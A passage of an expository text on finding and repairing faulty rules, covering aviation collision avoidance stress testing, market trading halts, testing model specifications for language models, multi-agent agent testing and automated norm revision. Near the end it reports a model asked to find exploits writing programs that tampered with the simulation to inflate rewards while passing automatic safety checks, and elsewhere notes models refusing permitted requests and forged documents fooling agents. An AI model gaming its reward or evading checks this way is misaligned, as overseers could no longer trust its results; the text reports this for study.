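| US halts trigger too easily | 1995 | April 1998 | About 3 years | No halt for a 10% fall late in the day |
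| No limits on single US stocks | May 2010 | June 2010 (pauses), April 2013 (bands) | Weeks, then 3 years | Over 1,000 halts in one morning |
| China's halts hasten selling | 4 January 2016 | 8 January 2016 | 4 days | No market-wide halts |

China could act quickly because one regulator was in charge and only had to switch a rule off. American exchanges had to agree with one another and with two regulators. Changing TCAS required agreement between standards bodies on two continents, new laws, and work on thousands of aircraft.

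It also took time to gather evidence about TCAS. A trading halt is obvious to everyone, but after a failed reversal the two aircraft usually miss each other by luck. Zeitlin and colleagues note that analysts found such events wherever they set up a programme to find them, which suggests that many others went unnoticed. According to Chabert, analysts had noticed part of the flaw in 1995, when they found that the version before 7.0 could fail to reverse if the other aircraft had no TCAS. Version 7.0 did not fully correct this.

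Some of the delay was useful. The change proposed in 2000 would have worked in about half of the relevant encounters and made some others worse. Chabert thinks that either this version or the later one might have helped at Überlingen, but airlines could hardly have installed even the first in the two years before the collision. In 2010, American exchanges avoided having to choose between a quick repair and a better one by introducing simple trading pauses within weeks and replacing them later. This is much harder for airlines, because every revision means upgrading equipment on each aircraft.

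But most of the delay came after the engineers had a good fix. They had a mature draft by 2004, four years after they found the flaw, and the fix took another eleven years to reach the whole European fleet.

In American markets, each revision of the rules for halting trading addressed the most recent failure and made the opposite one more likely. In 1997, trading halted unnecessarily, so the exchanges made halts rarer. In 2010, trading continued when it should have stopped, so they added limits on single stocks. In 2015, those limits stopped trading too often. Before adopting the 1998 rules, the exchanges could have asked what would happen if prices collapsed at 2:45 p.m.

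## Finding missed cases before deployment

The American exchanges could have found the late-afternoon gap in their 1998 rules by asking one question, but only if someone had thought to ask it. Random testing doesn't require that insight, but it seldom finds rare failures, so researchers have written programs that look for failures deliberately. Some search a simulation for events that would make a policy fail. Others write awkward requests that expose faulty rules in the documents that govern language models.

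### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any system fails if enough goes wrong. For example, no rule for your car would prevent a crash if an oncoming driver swerved into your lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the *most likely* way a system can fail.

Their method needs a simulator that contains the system and everything that could disturb it, such as the wind or other people's decisions. Write xₜ for the disturbance at time t, sₜ for the situation at that time, and p(xₜ | sₜ) for the probability of that disturbance in that situation. The aim is to find the sequence of disturbances that maximises

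p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among all the runs that end in failure. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and earns a reward at each step:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end,
- a fixed reward R if the run ends in failure, and
- −d if the run ends safely, where d measures how far it was from failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is also the most likely.

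*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a crossing while a pedestrian moves freely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of three seconds the pedestrian walks on with probability 90%, pauses with probability 9% or runs with probability 1%. A run that ends in a crash earns R = 0, while a safe run loses 1,000 points, plus 10 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end.

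| Pedestrian | Result | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks, walks, walks | Safe by 5 m | 73% | −0.3 | −1,050 | −1,050.3 |
| Walks, pauses, walks | Safe by 1 m | 7.3% | −2.6 | −1,010 | −1,012.6 |
| Pauses, pauses, runs | Crash | 0.008% | −9.4 | 0 | −9.4 |
| Walks, pauses, runs | Crash | 0.08% | −7.1 | 0 | −7.1 |

The points for distance make a near miss score better than an uneventful run, so the program tries more runs like the near miss. Once it has found some crashes, the logarithms give the likelier ones better scores. Without the fixed 1,000 points, a likely run that missed by 10 cm would score −3.6, which is better than either crash.

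Random testing would produce the likeliest crash in this example about once in 1,200 runs. A simulated aircraft encounter can last 50 steps and has far more possible disturbances at each one, so Lee and colleagues use a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the beginning, the program follows disturbances it has already tried, and occasionally adds a new one. At each point it picks the disturbance with the highest Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average total reward that followed this disturbance, N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the program has tried this disturbance there, and c is a constant. The second term favours disturbances it has rarely tried.
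2. When it reaches a situation it has not visited before, it fills in the rest of the run at random.
3. It updates the averages for every disturbance along the way and keeps the best run so far.

The US Federal Aviation Administration gave the researchers ACAS X, the replacement for TCAS, as a finished program whose internal workings they could not see, so they controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier situation by replaying them. A highway authority could test cars it didn't build in much the same way, if the manufacturers supplied their software.

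### Near-collisions between obedient aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X. They took the starting positions for 100 two-aircraft encounters from a model of American airspace based on radar data, and gave the search 2,000 runs for each encounter. It found a near-collision in 18 of the 100. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory after a short delay, so the near-collisions came from gaps in the rules.

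Several of the failures came from bad timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued its advisory but before the pilots reacted. The pilot advised to climb was therefore below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. Other failures required an unusually fast turn, or a pilot who moved the wrong way before complying. Lee and colleagues considered many of these cases extremely unlikely in real flight. ACAS X could prevent some of them by intervening earlier, but then it would also issue more unnecessary advisories.

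The encounters were already likely to end badly, and the search chose disturbances to make them worse, so the 18% figure does not measure how often ACAS X fails in the air.

With three aircraft all heading for the same point, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. One type of failure cannot happen with only two aircraft, so testing every possible pair would not have revealed it. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft between two others can receive contradictory messages, in which case it normally stays level while the others go around it. But in rare cases all three receive contradictory messages, get the same advisory, and converge without gaining any vertical separation. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without being guided toward it.

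Lee and colleagues also ran random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time as the tree search. Random sampling found no near-collisions, while the tree search found more the longer it ran.

A system may still be unsafe even if the search finds nothing. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed it. Koren and colleagues warn that the method can settle on one failure and miss a more likely one, and that it needs accurate models of everyone involved.

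That second requirement is the more serious limitation. Because the simulated pilots always complied in the end, the search could not have found a failure like the one at Überlingen, where a crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. A designer can add pilots who disobey to the simulator, but only after thinking of that possibility. The probabilities can also be wrong, especially if the agents learn.

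### Comparing a revision with the old rules

The same method can check whether a revision has made anything worse. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the search when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 runs, and those 28 came from 10 encounters. When they instead rewarded the search for failures of TCAS alone, they found 39 such runs from 22 encounters.

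Some of the ACAS X failures happened because the system waits longer than TCAS before issuing an advisory. The delay avoids many unnecessary advisories but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

These counts don't show which system is safer overall, because the search was only for bad cases. Ordinary simulations are better for that comparison, and in three large sets of encounters ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. The search adds a list of specific situations in which the new rules do worse. Such a list would have been useful to the engineers who repaired the reversal rules in TCAS. Their simulations showed no near-collisions caused by the repair, but later simulations did.

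### Requests that set two values against each other

A near-collision has an exact definition, but people often disagree about whether a language model's answer was a failure. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem at first by looking for requests that different models answered differently. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
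2. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values. It also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, from which the researchers identified a varied set of 300,000.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated judge then placed each model's answer on the scale.

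A user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting saying, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. A model can follow the instruction or protect the company from a bad decision, but it can't fully do both.

The disagreement about a request is the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

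The researchers counted D ≥ 1.5 as high. For example, D is 1.5 if six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

OpenAI trains its models to follow one published specification, so disagreement among them can reveal a faulty rule. The models should give similar answers to a request when the specification is clear about it. If its rules conflict or are vague, the training rewards different answers on different occasions, and each model may settle on a different one.

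To test this, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification. One model, o3, was in both groups, so it also judged its own answers. The researchers focused on requests where the judges faulted all five answers. If five different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them, whereas a single bad answer may only mean that one model disobeyed. The judges faulted all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those that strongly divided the OpenAI models. The rate rose with the amount of disagreement, from 0.7% of requests with the least to 9.7% of those with the most.

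Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to choose which requests to review. A reviewer would have to read about 10 of the requests with the most disagreement to find one where all five models failed, compared with about 140 of those with the least. Disagreement doesn't prove that a rule is faulty, though, since at least one model passed in more than 90% of the cases with the most disagreement.

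Some of these requests exposed the conflict mentioned earlier between "assume best intentions" and the safety rules. In these cases, the user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses, and the specification's section on forbidden content didn't mention that danger.

The specification required factual accuracy but did not make clear whether selective omission violates that requirement. This ambiguity emerged when a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. One of the models wrote it. OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, found that the answer complied because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet found a violation because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. Adding one sentence to the specification could resolve the ambiguity.

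The judges also differed in strictness. Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each faulted about 36%. But each judge was sometimes more lenient than the others, so strictness alone doesn't explain their disagreements.

### Flaws that every model shares

Looking for disagreement between models cannot reveal a fault that they all handle in the same way. For example, OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the specification, which required models to present any point of view on request and included an example where the model helps a tobacco company without moralising. One could reply that the specification also required accuracy. Either way, two of its rules conflicted, and a search for disagreement would have missed the conflict because the models agreed.

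Models can also disagree when the rules are fine. The researchers acknowledge in a summary of the work that differences in training could explain part of the disagreement. They add that the values came from conversations with Claude, and that Claude models did most of the scoring.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by examining the text of the specification instead of the models' behaviour. The researchers divided OpenAI's specification, as it stood in August 2026, into 405 rules. Most of the more than 80,000 possible pairs contain unrelated rules, so they sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and authority, and Claude Opus 5 looked for conflicts within each group. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied, explain why no answer could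 satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the specification resolved the conflict.

The search cost about $56 and reported 13 conflicts. Two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to some code and return only the code, but the code contains a syntax error. The rule against changing anything the user didn't ask to change conflicts with the rule that code should run.

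The burden of proof made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the same groups but asked only for conflicts, it reported 221, and three were real. When they gave it the entire specification in a single prompt, it reported 16, none of them real.

This method finds conflicts between pairs of rules at the same level of authority. It doesn't look for conflicts that arise only when three rules combine, or for gaps, where there is no rule to compare, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed.

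### A bad rule or a disobedient model?

When a model breaks a rule, the fault may lie in the model, the judge or the rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares all three. The researchers took 118 statements from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write test requests, keeping 20 per statement. Sixteen models answered them. The main measure uses a company's model both to answer and to judge, since the researchers reason that the model should at least satisfy the company's rules by its own judgement.

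Anthropic's model complied in 82% of the tests, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. These models are now old. The researchers also chose requests that produced a range of good and bad answers, so the scores don't show how often the models broke rules in ordinary use.

The explanations behind the scores are more useful for revision than the scores themselves. For example, OpenAI's specification called for brief refusals without preaching, and Claude models often failed because their refusals were long and sometimes judgemental. The rule was clear and already covered these cases; the models failed because another company had trained them to behave differently.

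Nearly all the models also scored badly on a rule about preventing imminent harm, which required them to admit their lack of expertise and offer only generic advice. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The rule overreached by forbidding behaviour that served its own purpose. Judged by their scores alone, the models would have seemed unsafe, and training them to score higher would have made them less helpful in an emergency.

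SpecEval tests one statement at a time, so it is less suited to finding conflicts between statements. Zhang and colleagues found that many violations came from trade-offs between principles.

### Testing groups of language-model agents

All these tests examine one model in conversation with one user. OpenAI's public tests of its own specification also cover only text conversations, and the company used separate internal tests for models that act as agents. A rule could pass all these tests and still fail when agents interact.

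Some automated searches from 2026 come closer. *X-AgentRed* (2026) looks for harm that arises from innocent requests when an agent uses many online services. Claude Opus 4.8 invents scenarios in a simulation with 30 services and 914 tools, then uses the results to improve them. The researchers generated 250 scenarios for each of four target models. They counted a scenario only if two judge models both confirmed that harm occurred, that its cause was plausible and that the user's requests were harmless. This is a sensible way to look for gaps because it excludes cases where somebody set out to do harm. But each target works alone, so the search covers interactions between services and not between agents. *CONTRA* (2026) has a similar limit, since it searches for harmless-looking settings that lead a single agent to behave badly with no attacker involved.

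Experiments on whole groups of agents mostly use scenarios that researchers designed. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 15 such scenarios. The researchers kept each agent's role, instructions and goals fixed and changed only how the agents interacted, such as who could talk to whom or who had authority. If harm then appeared, the interaction was the likely cause. According to *EAIR* (2026), which studies similar risks inside companies, these harms occurred with some regularity and existing safeguards on single agents did not prevent them.

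Such controls matter because a failure in a multi-agent system can come from a single agent rather than from how the agents work together. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, warns that researchers can easily mistake one for the other. A good test therefore also measures the agents separately, as *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) does. In that experiment, agents looked up 180 facts in a set of documents that included a forgery. Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own accepted the forged version of 22 facts. When the much stronger Claude Opus 5 delegated the reading to Haiku 4.5, the pair accepted 20. The stronger model gave almost no protection, so a company that had tested only Opus 5 would have misjudged the risk. The experiment used one run per fact and one type of document, so the exact numbers could easily change.

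Developers can also look for missed cases by causing faults on purpose. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and then injecting faults, such as a missing agent, a delayed reply or a corrupted message, to see whether the damage spreads. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, calls to the language model and calls to other software. Its users still have to read the traces themselves to work out what went wrong.

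Reading traces can be worthwhile. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 recorded failures of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the trace contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. In about a third of the runs, agents noticed an error but never properly repaired it.

Adaptive stress testing would be hard to apply directly to such groups. The method needs a probability for every disturbance, and nobody has the equivalent of radar records for conversations between software agents. It also needs many runs. In *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026), which tests the rules of a digital currency, each round with language-model agents took 45 to 90 seconds. The search of a single ACAS X encounter used up to 100,000 steps, and at 45 seconds each, that many would take 52 days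 on one machine. The paper's large experiments used simpler programs instead, at a thousandth of the cost. Because these programs copy how language models typically behave, they are probably less likely to do something nobody expected.

Language models can also simulate people and institutions. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), they play a treasury, a central bank or a parliament under different written charters, and a separate model judges whether they behave corruptly. This tests a policy for a group quite directly, but *GPS-Bench* (2026) cautions that such simulations can look plausible without matching what real actors do. This concern is smaller when the deployed agents will be the same language models used in the simulation.

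A program that searches through enough combinations will find some apparent weaknesses by chance. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) guards against this by using half the tasks to look for weaknesses and the other half to confirm them. In tests of two small language models, one way of organising the agent's work looked 3.75 percentage points better than the basic method in the first half, but the advantage disappeared in the second. None of the 20 comparisons in the two studies was confirmed. A designer who relied only on the first half would have revised the system to fix a weakness that probably didn't exist.

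## Revising rules automatically from recorded behaviour

When tests or accidents show that a rule misses cases, a program can do part of the work of writing a better one. It generates many versions of the rule, checks each against recorded behaviour and keeps the best. Researchers have tried this with speed limits, fines, and the written rules of language-model agents. The new rules usually do much better on the records used to produce them, but researchers have rarely tested them on anything else. In a traffic experiment that included such a test, more than half of the improvement disappeared.

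### Weaker, stronger and altered rules

In 2022, Dell'Anna and colleagues published a method called *Data-Driven Norm Revision*. It starts from traces that an evaluator has already labelled good or bad for the objective. Since a rule is a classifier, its accuracy is the share of traces on which it agrees with the evaluator:

accuracy = (good traces that comply + bad traces that violate) / all traces

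The program can change a rule in three ways:

- *Weakening* makes it forbid less. The program narrows the condition or the forbidden state, or brings the deadline forward.
- *Strengthening* makes it forbid more. The program widens the condition or the forbidden state, or puts the deadline back.
- *Altering* can combine both, for example by widening the condition while narrowing the forbidden state.

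To weaken a rule, the program searches the traces that violate it for facts that would exempt some of them. To strengthen a rule, it searches the traces that comply for facts that would make some of them violations. It ignores the labels at this stage, so many of the candidate revisions are bad. It then calculates each candidate's accuracy and keeps the most accurate one.

Suppose a vehicle that reaches kilometre 2 may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 4. Four vehicles make these journeys (the numbers are invented):

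| Journey | Top speed in km 1, 2, 3 | Label | Original: 70 from km 2 | Weaker: 90 from km 2 | Stronger: 70 from km 1 | Altered: 90 from km 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 65, 60 | good | complies | complies | complies | complies |
| 2 | 75, 80, 75 | good | violates (wrong) | complies | violates (wrong) | complies |
| 3 | 60, 110, 60 | bad | violates | violates | violates | violates |
| 4 | 100, 65, 65 | bad | complies (wrong) | complies (wrong) | violates | violates |
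| Accuracy | | | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The original rule wrongly forbids journey 2 and wrongly allows journey 4. To weaken the rule, the program compares journeys 2 and 3, which both violate it. Of these, only journey 3 includes a speed above 90, so a limit of 90 exempts only journey 2. To strengthen the rule, the program compares journeys 1 and 4, which both comply. In journey 4, the vehicle exceeded 70 before the rule applied, so the program starts the rule at kilometre 1. Only an alteration can make both changes at once.

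The altered rule is perfect on these four journeys, but so is any limit from 80 to 99. The data are not enough to choose between these limits, although the choice would matter on a real road.

### Why the program doesn't look for a perfect rule

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding whether any rule classifies every trace correctly is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed rule, but nobody knows a method that always determines quickly whether a correct one exists. Such a method would also give quick solutions to a large family of other hard problems.

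The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a problem about rules. 3-SAT asks whether you can make each variable in a list true or false so that every statement in another list holds. A typical statement is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The proof uses a state s, a state t, and two states for each variable xᵢ: uᵢ stands for true and vᵢ for false. It then picks traces that leave the rule almost no freedom:

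1. The trace (s, t) is bad, so the rule must forbid it. Together with a few other traces, this forces s to be the condition and t the forbidden state.
2. The trace (s, vᵢ, uᵢ, t) is good, so a deadline must fall between s and t. At least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is therefore a deadline.
3. The trace (s, vᵢ, t, s, uᵢ, t) is bad, so at least one of the two is not a deadline. Exactly one of them is, which amounts to making xᵢ true or false.
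4. Each statement becomes a good trace. The one above becomes (s, u₁, v₂, u₃, t), which complies only if u₁, v₂ or u₃ is a deadline, in other words only if the statement holds.

A perfect rule for these traces therefore exists exactly when all the statements can hold together, so a fast method for finding perfect rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The researchers proved the same about finding a perfect rule within a given distance of an existing one, a problem that arises when people have already accepted a rule and want to change it as little as possible.

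Sometimes no perfect rule exists. For example, no conditional prohibition can separate the good trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) from the bad trace (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃), because such a rule depends on the order of states and not on how long each one lasts.

The 2022 program therefore looks for a better rule, not necessarily the best one. Since n facts can combine in 2ⁿ ways, it considers only a few facts of each kind, choosing those closest to the current rule, and never more than 1,024 combinations of them. This keeps the search fast, but it can miss a good rule. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a 10 km/h limit on a road where 30 would be fine. The eight speeds in the data closest to 10 might go no higher than 24, so a single revision could not reach 30. Several revisions could in principle, but in their experiments repeated revision brought no further gain.

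### A hundred simulated motorways

The researchers tested the program on a simulated 10 km stretch of motorway with cars and lorries. Each of the 100 simulations started with a random speed rule and ran until 1,500 vehicles had driven through. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the rule, and the other quarter ignored it and drove as fast as they could. A journey was labelled good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second throughout. The researchers gave the program these labels but not the criteria behind them.

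| Rule | Gaps | Overreach | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 3% | 54% |
| Weakened | 44% | under 1% | 56% |
| Strengthened | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Altered | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| Altered, but chosen at random from the candidates | 29% | 20% | 51% |

The random starting rules were mostly too permissive, so weakening them achieved little. They were also easy to outperform. About half of the journeys were good, so a rule that permitted everything would have been right about half the time, and a competent designer would probably start with a more accurate rule.

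The last row shows that an alteration picked at random was slightly worse, on average, than leaving the rule alone. Nearly all the benefit came from comparing candidate alterations with the data, so revising rules without that check may make them worse.

If agents must obey several rules, checking each rule separately is not enough. In an example from the paper, a program revises two rules separately and produces one that permits all four journeys in the data and another that forbids all four. Two of the journeys are good and two are bad, so each rule is right half the time, but the rules are never right about the same journey. A driver who obeyed both could not make any of the journeys, including the good ones. The program can avoid this by scoring the rules together. When it did so for a speed limit and a minimum following distance, a stricter measure of accuracy that covers both rules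 rose from 47% to 68%.

### Why most of the improvement disappeared

Two more tests used journeys that the program had not seen. For the first, the researchers held back a quarter of the journeys from each simulation. The altered rules were 78% accurate on these as well, compared with 53% for the originals. For the second, they ran new simulations with no speed rule in force. The original rules were 50% accurate on these journeys and the altered ones 59%. Median accuracy rose only from 61% to 62%, so much of the gain came from a minority of the rules.

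A rule *overfits* when it matches peculiarities of the data that produced it instead of the pattern the designer cares about. Here the peculiarity was the old rule. While a speed limit is in force, three quarters of the drivers stay below it, and many of the others get stuck behind them. Without it, speeds and queues change, and vehicles make journeys unlike any in the original data. This is another example of the Lucas critique, because what the program learned about traffic under one rule did not hold under another. The journeys that the researchers held back for testing came from the same traffic as the rest, so they could not reveal the problem, and a designer who relied on that test alone would have expected 78%.

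The old rule can lead the program to revise it in the wrong direction. Suppose a speed limit is so low that it causes a traffic jam. Every journey takes too long, so the evaluator labels them all bad, yet they all comply because nobody can go fast enough to break the limit. The record therefore contains only gaps, which the program closes by forbidding more. An even lower limit, which every recorded journey would violate, would be 100% accurate on this record and would make the jam worse. The road needs a higher limit, but the data contain no fast journeys that could show this. Dell'Anna and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest collecting traces under several rules, and possibly under none.

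The researchers did not rerun the simulator with the revised rules in force. The accuracy figures therefore show how well the new rules classify past journeys, not whether they would reduce emissions or journey times. Testing that would require enforcing the new rules and recording how drivers respond.

### Changing the penalty instead

Sometimes the content of a rule is acceptable, but too many or too few agents obey it. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) change only the penalty. Their example is a ring road where a city council wants short journeys and few stationary cars.

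The method learns from traffic data with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities. On the ring road, it estimates how often the council meets its objectives when drivers obey the limit and how often when they break it, separately for light and heavy traffic and for a clear or obstructed road. In each of these situations,

P(met) = P(met | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(met | broken) × P(broken)

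Suppose, with invented numbers, that the council meets its objectives 80% of the time when drivers obey the limit and 40% of the time when they don't. If drivers break the limit half the time, the council meets its objectives 60% of the time overall. Cutting violations by one percentage point raises this rate by 0.4 points, so to reach a target of 70%, violations must fall by 25 points, to 25%.

To convert this into a penalty, the council must know the largest penalty each type of driver will accept in order to speed. The simulation has four types. Cautious drivers prefer to drive slowly, and the other three types will accept at most 0, 1 or 2 units. If all four are equally common, half of the drivers still have a reason to speed when the penalty is 1, but only a quarter do when it is 2. The council should therefore raise the penalty from 1 to 2.

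With four possible penalties in each of four situations, there are 256 combinations to search. The method that calculates the size of the change found a good combination after 5 steps on average. A simpler version, which decides only whether to raise or lower the penalty, needed about 15. The paper compares the average of these two with an average of 92 steps for three methods that ignore the traffic data, but one very slow method accounts for most of that figure. A fairer comparison is with the best of the three, which needed 31 steps, and the methods that use the data are still clearly faster.

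The results also show when to revise a rule instead of its penalty. In one scenario, most drivers were cautious and the limit was only 3 metres per second. In light traffic with an obstacle, the council met its objectives only if drivers broke the limit between 9% and 17% of the time. The right fine can produce that rate, as in the earlier example where a €5 fine made an absurdly low limit tolerable. But a limit that works only when drivers break it at a certain rate is probably wrong.

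*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by the same group, extends the approach to several rules at once. Both versions assume that the designer knows the agents' preferences. A real council would have to estimate those preferences, and drivers who expected this would have reason to appear more sensitive to fines than they are.

### Evolving a constitution

Language-model agents often follow rules written in ordinary language. Revising these rules requires rewriting text, not just changing a number, and another language model can do this. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search in which a model repeatedly rewrites constitutions, mostly building on those that score best.

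The constitution governs six agents on a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn. It can move, rest, gather, deposit, send a message, give resources away, steal or attack. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited least, so at most two of the six survive and agents have a reason to sabotage one another.

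The researchers score each game by

S = max(0, 0.5 × P + 0.3 × V − 0.2 × C)

Here P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the number of hostile acts divided by ten, capped at 1. Since at most a third of the agents can survive, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.6.

The search began with a constitution that instructed agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B received a constitution with its scores and wrote a version intended to improve on it, which the researchers tested in two games. The same model controlled the agents. The search kept three separate populations of constitutions so that one bad idea could not take over all of them, and every five rounds the best constitutions spread to the other populations.

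| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0 | 26% | 10% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62% |
| One-shot design by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 55% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 1% |

The winning constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. If you carry anything your team needs, deposit it at once.
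2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you carry nothing useful and are standing on a resource your team needs, gather it.
4. Move towards whatever your team lacks most.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a message only from a square with at least two units your team needs.
7. Do not attack or steal unless another agent has attacked you in the same turn.

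These rules work largely because sending a message uses up a turn. Under the general principles, one agent carrying wood that its team needed reasoned that honesty required sharing information, so it announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it. The first evolved rule removes that choice. The search found this rule in round 23, and the best score rose to 0.577.

Kumar and colleagues played the game ten times with the winning constitution and scored at least 0.55 each time, so the result is not a lucky run. But they tested the rules in the environment that had shaped them. Two of the ten games came from the search, and the simulation used a fixed random seed, so the agents probably played on the same map every time. The researchers leave open whether the rules would work elsewhere, and some probably would not. Agents that hardly ever spoke could do badly in a game where they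 could send messages without giving anything up, or where one agent knew something vital. The full text of the seventh rule also includes the reason that avoiding conflict "protects score", which applies only within the game.

The comparison with Claude's one-shot design is also less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt in their appendix omits the scoring formula and describes the game as having no explicit winner. It also limits each agent to carrying one resource at a time, whereas the game's specification sets no limit. The search received scores after every attempt. A designer with the formula and a few trial games might have come much closer to 0.556.

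The arithmetic is also inconsistent. With one agent removed every ten turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns in total. According to the appendix, an agent gathers one unit per turn, so the group could not collect the 300 units that the two projects need, or reach 91% completion. The simulation must differ from its description somewhere. The ranking of the constitutions may well be right, but nobody could reproduce the scores from the paper alone.

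Searches can also get stuck. The best constitutions from five separate searches scored between 0.255 and 0.577, and under the lowest-scoring one, the agents spent 65% of their actions on messages and gifts. But each search costs $50 to $100, so a designer can afford to run several.

### What the reviser needs to see

A reviser can see from a single score that something is wrong, but not what. In the motorway example, the weaker and stronger rules were both 75% accurate, but they needed opposite repairs because one still had a gap and the other still overreached.

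In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) tested how much this matters in *iterative policy synthesis*, where a language model writes a program for the agents, then rewrites it based on how they did. These programs are policies in the reinforcement-learning sense, since they choose each agent's actions. But all ten agents run the same program, so each revision changes the whole group's behaviour, as a new rule would.

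In one game, agents earn points by picking apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Agents lose a point for cleaning. The model revised its program three times. In half of the tests it received only the average reward, and in the other half it also received measures such as how equally the agents shared the rewards and how long the apples lasted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents earned a combined 2.75 points per step with the extra measures and 1.79 without them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.37 and 1.14.

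Gallego's explanation is that the average reward is low both when too few agents clean and when too many do. The extra measures distinguish the two cases because the apples run out when there are too few cleaners, whereas the cleaners do the work while others collect the fruit when there are too many. The programs fit this explanation. With the extra measures, the model wrote a program that assigned more cleaners as the river got dirtier. Without them, it wrote one that allowed only four of the ten agents to clean. In a second game with no river, where the reward alone was informative enough, the extra measures made almost no difference. The evidence is thin, with three runs per setting and overlapping results, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that anyone revising a rule should count the cases it misses separately from the cases where it applies but shouldn't.

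More measures do not protect against cheating, however. Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits. It wrote five programs that changed the simulated world directly instead of acting within it, and all five passed the automatic safety checks. The most effective attacks multiplied the cheating agent's reward by up to 59, and the social measures improved too. If the reviser or the agents can alter the records, every measure may improve while the rules get worse, so the records have to be protected from both.

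### Do more rules help?

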